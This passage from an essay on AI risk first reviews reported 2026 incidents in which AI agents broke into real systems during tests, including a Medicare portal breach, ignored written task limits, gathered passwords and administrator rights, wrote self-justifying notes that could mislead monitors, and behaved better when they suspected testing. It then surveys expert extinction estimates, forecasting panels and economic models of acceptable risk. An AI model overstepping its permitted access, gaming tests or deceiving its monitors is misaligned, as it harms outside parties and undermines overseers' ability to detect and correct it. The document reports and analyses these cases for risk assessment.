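GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both score zero, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it expected the attack to fail, so an easier target might have changed its result. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because the model correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might behave differently if it thought they were real.

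In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic agrees that nine of the 43 runs affected real people or organisations. The company had already investigated four other incidents, all from security tests built by one outside partner. The models' behaviour was more excusable in those tests, because their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched its records for more cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had picked out. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

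That is only partly reassuring. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in an earlier incident, because the model's notes made its actions look justified. A search that relies on a model to judge such notes could have the same weakness.

### OpenAI's list and the Medicare breach

In September 2026, OpenAI began publishing reports of misbehaviour by its agents. The first batch covered six incidents and came with a new process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one incident, an agent removed an "obligation to be subservient" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). In October, the company added four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. OpenAI rated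 two of the new cases "critical" but took months to discover and disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

The Medicare breach shows how long it can take to discover and report an incident. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) draws its timeline from press reports and OpenAI's account. On 18 June, an OpenAI model reached four Australian government systems. One was a page of statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the model ran its own instructions on that page's server. OpenAI noticed in mid-August, while reviewing earlier training and evaluation runs because of the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The agency that runs Medicare alerted Australia's cyber-intelligence service five days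 later.

Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable" (Forlini, *OpenAI's agent hacked Australia's Medicare website*, 2026). OpenAI later admitted to an Australian inquiry that its first responses "fell short" (Information Age, *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, 2026).

This case is better evidence about detection than about motive. The agent was in training or under evaluation, not working for a customer, and the safeguard that clearly failed was the company's supervision of its own runs. A company's list of its own incidents also cannot show how often they happen, because it omits any the company has not noticed. Regulators now require some incident reports, and the US Federal Trade Commission has demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic.

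### Which premises the cases support

The evidence is clearest for the second premise, that training does not reliably produce the intended goals. OpenAI wanted its agents to solve each task by the stated method, but many worked for a passing score instead. Langosco's game-playing agent similarly ran past the coin, though there is no evidence that it understood what its makers wanted. The agents in July, by contrast, wrote down the limits of their task and then ignored them. This fits Bostrom's point that a system can know what people meant and still do something else, and it weakens the objection that models which understand instructions well will follow them.

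The agents' behavior also gives some support to the third premise. They collected passwords, computing resources and administrator rights, which were all useful for passing a test. They could do this without wanting power, and the premise doesn't require that they want it.

The evidence on the fourth premise is mixed. People caught the British case within days, but OpenAI took about two months to notice the Medicare breach. False records and self-serving reasoning make oversight harder because investigators rely heavily on what models write. The cooperation among agents at OpenAI adds a difficulty that the usual argument about a single deceptive system leaves out, because a company that tests one agent at a time would not learn what hundreds can do together.

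None of the cases tested whether an AI system could escape permanently. The models behind the attack on Hugging Face ran on OpenAI's computers, and the attack lost its coordinators when their runs ended. The agents also did not have to withstand a determined effort to shut them down everywhere at once. The closest thing to resistance was Mythos 5's three attacks despite a written prohibition, but that prohibition was in a summary of the model's own work, not an order from a person.

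The central point of the February judgement therefore still holds, although the break-in showed more capacity for sustained, independent work than "early signs" suggests. The report's remark about models that recognise tests is more important now because it affects how to interpret the most encouraging results.

### Warning or repairable fault

One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last. The table gives some support to that view, because attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to the more capable Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If models hold back mainly because an attack looks too difficult, they will attack more often as they improve.

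One argument that the fault can be repaired is that the conditions were unusual. The testers had turned filters off, some tasks were impossible, and AISI had left internet access open. These conditions can all be changed, and some already have been. AISI now wants a specific reason before it grants internet access, and it is adding live monitoring and checks that each task has a permitted solution. OpenAI has deactivated the research model behind most of the attack. The Claude models that came after Mythos 5 almost never attacked in the simulated challenges.

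That last result would be the strongest evidence that developers have repaired the models if the newer models had not also become much better at recognizing the test. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer Claude models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether the newer models have better goals or only behave better when they suspect they are being tested. For now, the evidence that testers have repaired their test environments is stronger than the evidence that developers have repaired the models. Safer environments matter a good deal, but they protect outsiders only where someone has built them, and the Medicare breach happened in a run that nobody was watching closely.

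Determining whether the models themselves have improved would require tracing the behaviour to its source. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether a developer's planned fix would remove the cause. The Hugging Face inquiry covered neither question. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents were already setting up unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months before the attack.

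## How likely experts, economists and markets think disaster and rapid growth are

There are no past cases of AI causing human extinction from which to calculate its probability, so the percentages that researchers quote are degrees of belief. Someone who says 5% thinks the disaster is about as likely as drawing the only black ball from a bag of twenty. Some forecasters start from seemingly comparable events, such as pandemics, and adjust for how AI differs. Others break the disaster into steps, such as the five premises of the argument for a takeover, and multiply the probabilities of those steps.

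Weather forecasters make forecasts every day, so they can check whether events they give a 5% chance happen about 5% of the time. Forecasts of human extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction could happen only once and nobody would survive to compare it with the forecasts. The usual substitute is to give more weight to people with a good record on questions about the next year or two, but it is unclear how far that skill extends to events decades away.

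### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known figures come from 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues. Of these, 2,778 replied, and nearly all answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction.

When researchers estimated the chance of AI leading to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, from 1,321 replies, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The median was also 5% when the question covered only the next 100 years, and 10% when it named people's inability to control advanced AI as the cause.

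Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. Different people answered the two versions of the question, so no one contradicted themselves, but naming a cause seems to have raised the typical answer from 5% to 10%. It is therefore safer to read the two figures as the same rough judgement than as separate measurements.

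The median reflects a typical researcher's estimate, while the mean depends heavily on a worried minority. For example, five people who answered 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55% would produce the same median (5%) and mean (about 16%). Anyone who uses such estimates to decide how much to spend on safety, as Charles Jones does, could get quite different answers depending on which figure they use.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, gives several reasons in its *FAQ* to doubt that worried researchers were more likely to reply. The invitation did not mention risk, 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and only about 10% had a particular interest in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had given these effects little or very little thought, the median was still 5%. This is good evidence that activists did not drive the result. But it also means that people who had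 hardly considered the question gave the same median answer as everyone else, and many of them may have used 5% just to mean "unlikely, but not impossible".

Asking a different audience can change the answer far more. The organisers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard put an adapted version of the question to people who had chosen to attend, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. The newest survey of AI researchers is about policy. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of those surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour this without expecting a disaster, since even a 5% risk might well seem too high.

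### Forecasting panels

Panels have fewer participants, who think for longer and explain their answers. They often include superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests. In the first large panel on this subject, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster at 0.38%.

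The organisers now survey a standing panel several times a year. In May and June 2026, they asked how likely it was that an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for two scenarios. If AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the estimates are 1%, 5% and 10%.

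The 10% is therefore not the panel's overall forecast. In a separate study, economists put the odds of slow progress at 39%, moderate at 47% and rapid at 14%. Weighting the panel's estimates by these odds gives a rough overall risk of 3% to 7% by 2100, if the risk under moderate progress lies between the risks under slow and rapid progress. This range is only a guide, because the calculation mixes two groups of people and treats medians as averages.

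The panel disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt protective rules, though most members expected smaller disasters. The median expert gave a 62% chance that a single AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. The survey closed a month before the attack on Hugging Face, so the answers do not reflect it.

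Counting deaths also leaves out part of what people fear. Gradual disempowerment could permanently deprive people of power without killing a tenth of them. But a pandemic that terrorists created with AI's help might count, even though nobody would have lost control of an AI system.

The estimates in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* are much more alarming. Its panel of 272 experts judged 18 of 24 areas of AI risk at least 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years. But the threshold for a catastrophe was lower. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* gives it as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Widespread fraud could cause losses that large without threatening anyone's survival.

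Even so, the two panels are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent, a 10% chance of each would mean an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe in five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave at most a 25% chance of their 50-death or $100 billion event by 2031. The risks surely overlap, and damage to democracy or privacy may account for some of the difference. People who consider 24 risks one at a time may also not notice the total risk their answers imply.

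### Scenario writing and insurers' methods

Panels can only forecast events that someone has thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that thinking of them is the harder part with frontier AI. Drug regulators can look for liver damage because doctors already know what it looks like, but nobody has a list of what an advanced AI system might do. People also tend to assume that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen, which the writer Nassim Taleb named the Lucretius problem.

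The proposed remedy comes from terrorism insurance. The US government asks insurers to estimate their losses from invented attacks, which it describes in great detail. In one, a car bomb spreads radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. Carpenter and colleagues would do the same for AI, in a repeating cycle:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a disaster, including who acts, in what order, and where somebody could have prevented it.
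2. Underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how likely the story is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates when real accidents happen.
4. The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and writes another.

In the simplest model, the total loss over a period t is X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t), where N(t) is the number of disasters and each Z is the cost of one. The expected loss per year is the yearly rate of disasters times their average cost. Suppose no AI disaster has happened yet, but underwriters judge that one scenario has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year and would cost $200 billion, while another has a 1-in-10,000 chance and would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss from the two scenarios is $200 million plus $1 billion, or $1.2 billion a year, whereas an estimate based only on past losses would be zero.

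Carpenter and colleagues want different people to write the scenarios and to price them. This seems wise because detail makes a scenario more convincing, even though each added step that has to happen makes it less likely. An underwriter who did not write the scenario has less reason to mistake a convincing scenario for a likely one.

The method is weakest at estimating probability. In the Atlanta exercise, insurers estimate only their losses, which they can work out from a map and their own policies. They have no comparable records for the chance of an AI takeover, so an underwriter's estimate of it would be just another expert opinion. Insurers also couldn't pay claims after human extinction. The method looks more useful for finding neglected dangers and pricing survivable ones than for settling whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10%.

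### What economists expect for growth

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports the most thorough survey of economists. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team collected forecasts from 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The questions took eight hours on average. Only about 3% of the 4,866 experts contacted took part, so the team reweighted the economists' answers by experience and region.

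Participants first gave odds for three levels of AI ability in 2030. In the moderate case, AI can do almost any freelance programming job that takes an experienced person up to five days. In the rapid case, no freelance programmer can outperform it, it runs companies as well as a highly competent chief executive, and it shortens years of research to months or even days. The average economist gave the rapid case a 14% chance. Participants then forecast US economic growth overall and for each case.

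| Group | Yearly growth 2025–29, overall | Yearly growth 2045–49, overall | 2045–49 if AI progress is rapid | 10th to 90th percentile if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

US growth had averaged 2.4% over the previous five years, so the economists expected AI to improve greatly but the economy to grow about as fast as before. Like Narayanan, they most often attributed this to slow adoption. They also noted that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade wars may offset some of the gains. Even the 3.5% growth in the rapid case is lower than the US average from 1951 to 1973, although it would make the economy about 25% larger in 2050 than 2.5% growth would.

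The forecasts for who benefits change more. If progress is rapid, the median economist expects labour's share of income to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71%. The share of adults in the labour force is expected to fall from 62% to 55%, with AI causing roughly 10 million of the job losses. People who write about gradual disempowerment worry about changes in the same direction, but much larger ones.

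Karger and colleagues split the variance in economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 into its sources. Disagreement about growth within a given scenario for AI progress accounted for 16% of the total, and disagreement about how likely each scenario was accounted for only 0.3%. Nearly all the rest came from individual forecasters' own uncertainty. This contradicts an earlier argument by Tom Cunningham, an economist at METR, that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become. However, each scenario was broad, so two people who both assumed rapid progress may have imagined different AI systems. The survey also displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards them.

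Karger and colleagues did not ask for the probability of a catastrophe, so none of these figures is a forecast of disaster. Their instructions told anyone who thought human economic activity might cease to enter growth of −100% at the relevant percentile. But participants gave at most a 10th, a 50th and a 90th percentile, so someone who saw a 5% chance of extinction could give almost the same three numbers as someone who saw none. A median of 2.5% therefore does not show that extinction is unlikely. Some economists mentioned existential risk, war or social collapse in their written explanations, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary for general readers, *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*.

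In July 2026, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) announced a more urgent appeal from more than 200 signatories, including sixteen Nobel laureates. They say that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. They want more research on the economic effects, and policies that help AI complement people instead of replacing them. The announcement gives no growth forecast or probability, and does not mention extinction or loss of control. It need not contradict the economists' forecasts, since a 14% chance of rapid progress is enough to justify saying that AI "could" transform the economy.

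### What interest rates can reveal

Market prices may contain better information than surveys because investors, unlike survey respondents, lose money if they are wrong. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish proposed using real interest rates (rates after inflation) to test whether investors expect AI to cause rapid growth or disaster, and they developed the idea in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*. People have less reason to save if they expect to be dead soon, or if they expect to be much richer, because an extra dollar will then matter less to them. In both cases fewer people want to lend and more want to borrow, so real interest rates should rise.

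In the standard model, the real interest rate is r = ρ + λ + γg, where ρ is impatience, λ is the hazard rate of extinction, γ is risk aversion and g is the expected growth of consumption per person. If γ is 1, the rate rises by one percentage point for each additional point of expected growth or yearly extinction risk.

When Chow and colleagues first wrote, 30-year inflation-protected US government bonds yielded less than 2%. They concluded that investors did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, in the next few decades. They also showed that, across countries, higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real interest rates.

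A simple calculation suggests that low interest rates are good evidence that investors do not confidently expect upheaval, but weak evidence about whether they see a 5% or 10% chance of it. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and investors see a 10% chance that by then everyone will be either dead or so rich that the payment is practically worthless. The bond then loses 10% of its value today, which raises its yield by −ln(0.9)/30, or about 0.35 percentage points. Changes in government borrowing could easily hide an effect that small. A 50% chance would add 2.3 points, which would be hard to miss. Even a clear rise in rates would not show whether investors feared extinction or expected riches.

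Another objection is that bond traders may not have thought much about extinction, and those who have thought about it profit only if other traders come to agree with them before it happens. Workers who expect AI to take their jobs might also save more, which would lower rates. The link between growth and interest rates is also weaker than the formula implies. James Hamilton and colleagues, in *The Equilibrium Real Funds Rate* (2016), found it much weaker than economists usually assume.

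In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi tracked changes in US bond yields around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction. In the standard economic model, the fall means investors either expected less growth or thought extreme outcomes, good or bad, had become less likely.

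That result is surprising, but it depends on a small number of releases, and other news moves bond prices too. Prices respond only to what investors didn't expect, so an impressive model could lower yields if investors had expected a better one. The period studied ended well before AI agents could do most of what they did in 2026.

### Why the estimates differ so much

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of an AI disaster, ranging from below 0.01%, for the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10–20% and Yoshua Bengio's is 20%. The estimates differ partly because people define disaster differently. Some count only extinction, while others include any permanent loss of power. Many also don't give a time frame or say whether they assume governments will step in.

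Even specialists can misinterpret a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute once reported a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute corrected the wording after critics pointed out that experts had actually predicted what share of panel members would later say progress had been rapid. If every expert is sure that 23% of the panel will say so, the chance that a majority will is close to zero.

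Experts may also disagree because they know different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that many people highly skilled in machine learning have had little exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. Some of them might worry more if they read more about it. But people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety, so a link between reading and concern would not show who is right.

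*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the most direct attempt to find the source of the disagreement. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics and 11 concerned forecasters debated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The median sceptic put it at 0.12% and the median concerned forecaster at 20%, and weeks of discussion hardly brought them closer. But when the organisers asked about the next thousand years, and included outcomes such as a large fall in population or very low well-being, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned forecasters.

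The wider definition explains some of that convergence, but much of the dispute seems to be about timing. The sceptics thought that powerful AI would take longer to arrive and that people would have more chances to respond.

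## How much extinction risk faster growth could justify

Two people who both put the chance of extinction from AI at 5% can still disagree about whether to build it, because one may expect much greater benefits. The economist Charles Jones tried to calculate how much risk the benefits could justify, using two simple models. He presented them in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), and *American Economic Review: Insights* published them as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). Jones uses the models to find out which assumptions matter most, and does not recommend for or against stopping AI.

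Both models include a social planner, a single decision-maker who wants the best total outcome for everyone. In the switch-off model, the planner decides how long to run a dangerous AI, while in the launch model, the planner makes a single, final decision about whether to launch it.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

In the switch-off model, society can run an advanced AI for T years and then turn it off for good. While the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, from c0 to c0·e^(gT). Running it also carries a hazard rate δ of extinction, so humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). The model simplifies the mathematics by having all the growth and danger arrive at once and keeping consumption constant afterwards.

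Comparing the benefits of faster growth with the risk of extinction requires a common unit. Jones uses v(c), the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, each year is worth about $250,000. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so v is roughly 6 today.

Suppose the AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. Running it for one more year makes everyone 10% richer in every later year, but adds a 1% chance of losing all those years. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption (v = 6), that risk is equivalent to losing 6% of consumption in each later year. The 10% gain exceeds the 6% expected loss, so the planner keeps the AI running. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so v rises. Once v reaches 10, the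 expected loss equals the gain, and the planner switches the AI off.

In symbols, the planner chooses T to maximise e^(−δT)·u(c0·e^(gT)), where u(c) is the utility, or well-being, that people get from consumption c, and death counts as zero. Population and the discount rate multiply the whole expression, so they do not affect the best choice of T. Running the AI slightly longer changes expected utility at the proportional rate −δ + g·c·u′(c)/u(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar. Setting this to zero gives:

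v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)·c) = g/δ

Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into dollars, and dividing by c converts dollars into years of consumption.

How long it takes to reach v = 10 depends on risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, then v = 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Reaching v = 10 then requires ln(c) = 4, or a 55-fold increase in consumption, which takes 40 years at 10% growth. By comparison, US output per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. Over 40 years, a 1% annual hazard rate gives a total extinction risk of about one in three.

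If γ is 2, then v = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today. The planner runs the AI for 4.5 years and accepts a 4% risk. If γ is 3, the run lasts 2.4 years and the risk is about 2%.

If the hazard rate is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12% of a year's consumption, while the gain is only 10%, so the planner never switches the AI on. The break-even rate is 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year, whatever the value of γ. Risk aversion therefore determines how long to run the AI, but not whether to start. Jones describes both hazard rates as made up, and no forecasting method could reliably tell one from the other, yet at γ = 1 the planner runs the AI for 40 years if the rate is 1% and never starts it if the rate is 2%.

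The break-even hazard depends just as much on the growth rate. It falls to about 0.6% a year at 3.5% growth, the rate that the median economist in Karger and colleagues' study expected from rapid AI progress.

### A single gamble

In the launch model, the danger comes only once, at launch, and the planner cannot reverse the decision. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The planner measures welfare by adding up everyone's utility over time, with less weight on later years. Launching is worthwhile if the chance of survival times welfare after a successful launch (W₁) exceeds welfare without AI (W₀). The largest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − W₀/W₁.

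| What a successful launch brings | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 2 | Largest acceptable risk, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10% growth and half the death rate | 29.0% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and half the death rate | 30.4% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds little because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Someone who expected no growth without AI would therefore accept at most a one in 7 (14%) chance of extinction in exchange for unlimited consumption. But given the model's discounting, ordinary growth of 2% would provide half of that gain anyway, so the acceptable risk falls to one in 14 (7.1%).

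There is no such ceiling at γ = 1. The planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, a result that Jones finds unappealing. Even for 10% growth, the acceptable risk is 35% when γ is just above 1.

These cutoffs fall in the middle of the range of expert opinion. The median AI researcher's estimate of 5% is almost exactly the cutoff for 10% growth at γ = 2. A launch would be justified even at γ = 3 if the risk were 0.38%, the median superforecaster's estimate. At the researchers' mean of 16%, it would not be justified in either case unless AI also lengthened lives. The comparison is rough because the surveys asked about different periods and outcomes, but it shows that people with ordinary views about risk and wealth could reasonably support or oppose a launch.

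The ceiling on utility may be too low. Tom Houlden's 2024 extension of *The AI Dilemma* cites the economist Philip Trammell's objection that progress creates things no amount of money could buy before. The richest person a thousand years ago could not get antibiotics. If AI invented goods as valuable as that, unlimited wealth would be worth more than today's spending suggests, and the acceptable risk would rise.

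### Why longer lives change the answer

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. Apart from discounting, the second century of life adds as much to welfare as the first, whereas each extra dollar adds less than the last. At γ = 2, halving deaths increases discounted remaining years of life by a third, while infinite consumption raises total welfare by less than 8%. Jones explains the difference by noting that deaths from disease and deaths from extinction are measured in the same units, so the planner can trade one directly for the other.

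Discounting the future less lowers the acceptable extinction risk if AI brings infinite consumption without lengthening lives, because more of the future is at stake and the gain is still limited. In one example with low discounting, the acceptable risk falls to 3.1% at γ = 2 and 0.9% at γ = 3. If AI also halves the death rate, discounting less instead raises it to 91% at both values of γ.

The 91% comes from the model's effective discount rate, which combines impatience, births and deaths. In the example, this rate is 0.55% a year without AI and 0.05% with it. A constant yearly benefit is worth its yearly amount divided by the rate, so the future is worth about 180 years of life without AI and 2,000 with it. AI therefore makes the future about 11 times as valuable, which in the model justifies an extinction risk of up to about 10 in 11, or 91%.

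The 90% cutoff depends on choosing a rate very close to zero. With effective rates of 1% and 0.5%, the same formula gives a cutoff of about 52% at γ = 2. Caring about the distant future therefore does not by itself justify accepting a 90% chance of extinction.

A more basic problem is that these gains come from having more people rather than from each person living longer. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and the planner counts every additional person. The formula uses only the birth rate minus the death rate, so if the birth rate also fell by half a percentage point, the acceptable risk for 10% growth at γ = 2 would return to 4.9%, even though everyone would live twice as long.

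Jones anticipates part of this objection with a second example, in which the number of births each year is constant and AI doubles the length of life. A planner who does not discount the future would accept up to a 50% risk of extinction. Accepting a risk this large therefore does not require permanent population growth, but the population in this example still doubles.

*Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, a blog post by harsimony (2024), varies how much additional people count. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year and each new person counts in full, the acceptable extinction risk is 52%. If additional people count for less and less as the population grows, the acceptable risk can fall to 8%. Better forecasts of AI would not settle how much additional people should count, because that is an ethical question.

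### Whether extinction is just many deaths

The planner in these models treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, and that their view would lower the cutoffs.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) explains one reason for the difference. Suppose a selfish person faces a yearly risk m of dying while humanity survives and a yearly risk M of dying in an extinction. This person weights the utility of consumption t years ahead by (1 − m)^t·(1 − M)^t, so the two risks have the same effect. If each is 1%, the person discounts the future by about 2% a year.

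Someone who cares equally about all their descendants uses a weight of (1 − M)^t·(1 + n)^t, where n is the family's growth rate. Births can make up for individual deaths but not for extinction. In a family of constant size, n is zero, so only the 1% risk of extinction lowers the weight. Halving ordinary deaths has no value to that family unless it makes the family larger, while extinction ends everything the family cares about. Perversely, people who expect extinction discount the future more and so have less reason to pay to prevent it.

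This argument is persuasive to anyone who values the continuation of a family or a civilisation, but less so to a patient with cancer, who gains nothing from being replaced by a grandchild.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts only people who are already alive, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years. Launching it would then increase average life expectancy as long as (1 − x)·1,400 > 40, where x is the risk that it kills everyone. That holds for any risk below 97%.

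The 97% is a break-even point for life expectancy, but few people would want to take a gamble that close to it. At that risk, everyone would almost certainly die early, and the average would depend on a 3% chance of living for more than a thousand years. Bostrom notes that few people would even accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. If people discount future years by 3% a year, and face a constant yearly death rate that leaves them 40 more years on average, the break-even risk falls to about 44%. If AI added only 20 years to life and nobody discounted, the break-even risk would be 33%.

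The calculation gives no weight to people not yet born. Anyone who thinks extinction is bad mainly because it would prevent future generations from existing would therefore reject this starting point, even if people alive today would live much longer.

### Growth without AI, and choices between all and nothing

In the switch-off model, growth stops when the AI is switched off, so the planner has to choose between dangerous growth and no growth. Houlden instead allows the economy to grow by 2% a year without AI and spreads the risk over time. With 10% growth from AI, a 1% hazard rate and γ close to 1, the optimal length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. At γ = 2 or 3, the planner never switches it on. AI is less attractive here because it adds only eight percentage points to growth, and because extinction would destroy a future that would have become richer without it.

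In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code for a separate calculation of how long to pause AI. The error does not affect these running times.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) gives some of the strictest cutoffs. In its main example, γ is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and AI raises growth from 1.75% to 30%. The planner accepts at most a 0.28% risk of immediate extinction. The highest acceptable risk is 45% at γ = 1 and about 0.001% at γ = 2.

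Those small figures depend mainly on how the model values life. Jones chose the utility function so that a year of life would be worth six years of consumption, in line with what people pay for safety. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at subsistence, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence level. At γ = 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for someone who consumes $40,000 a year. People accept small risks of death for far less money than that value implies. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and everything else is unchanged, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16%.

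The 0.28% is therefore weak evidence that almost any risk is too high. The paper is more useful on two other points. The first is delayed disasters, since an AI system might serve people well at first and then fail to change course when its goals turn out to be flawed. In the main example, the planner would accept certain extinction if it came at least 196 years after AI took over, because at a 3% discount rate a loss that far away counts for only 0.28% of the same loss today. Most people would surely object to a plan certain to kill everyone in the 2220s, which is a strong reason not to use a 3% rate for decisions about extinction.

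The paper also makes room for outcomes between all and nothing. It divides the path to disaster into four uncertain steps:

1. AI that can do all valuable work better than people arrives, with probability p₁.
2. It takes over the most important decisions, with probability p₂.
3. Its goals are misaligned from the start, with probability p₃.
4. If they are not, they go wrong later and the system resists correction, with probability p₄.

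The total risk is p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄, which is about 19% if every step has a 50% chance. If powerful AI arrives but people keep control, growth rises and AI causes no extinction. Growiec and Prettner argue that growth could not explode under human control because human decisions would slow it down. But in the launch model, giving up explosive growth appears to be a small sacrifice for anyone with γ of 2 or more, because even infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%. Safer AI that brought much of the growth could therefore easily be the better choice.

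Both of Jones's models leave out the options of waiting for the risk to fall and paying to reduce it. There would probably also be more than one decision, and harsimony asks what would happen to a society that used such a cutoff at several turning points. If it accepted a 4.9% risk ten times, its total risk of extinction would be about 40%.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

The calculations so far assume that one planner chooses for everyone, based on the consumption of an average American. But an extra thousand dollars means more to a poor person than to a rich one, so poorer people may rationally accept more danger for growth. Jones expresses this through the value of a year of life, which rises with consumption. The same formulas give the highest yearly extinction risk at which different people would want to switch on an AI that brought them 10% growth.

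| Consumption | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the US average | 1.9% | 4.0% | 8.9% |
| US average | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |
| Twice the US average | 1.5% | 0.8% | 0.4% |

At γ = 2, a person on half the average would accept five times as much risk as a person on twice the average. The finding that poorer people would accept more risk is convincing, but the formula can't be used to calculate figures for the poorest countries. Below about $5,700 a year, it absurdly implies that life is worth less than death. Jones notes that a year of life should always be worth at least a year's consumption, since people must be alive to consume.

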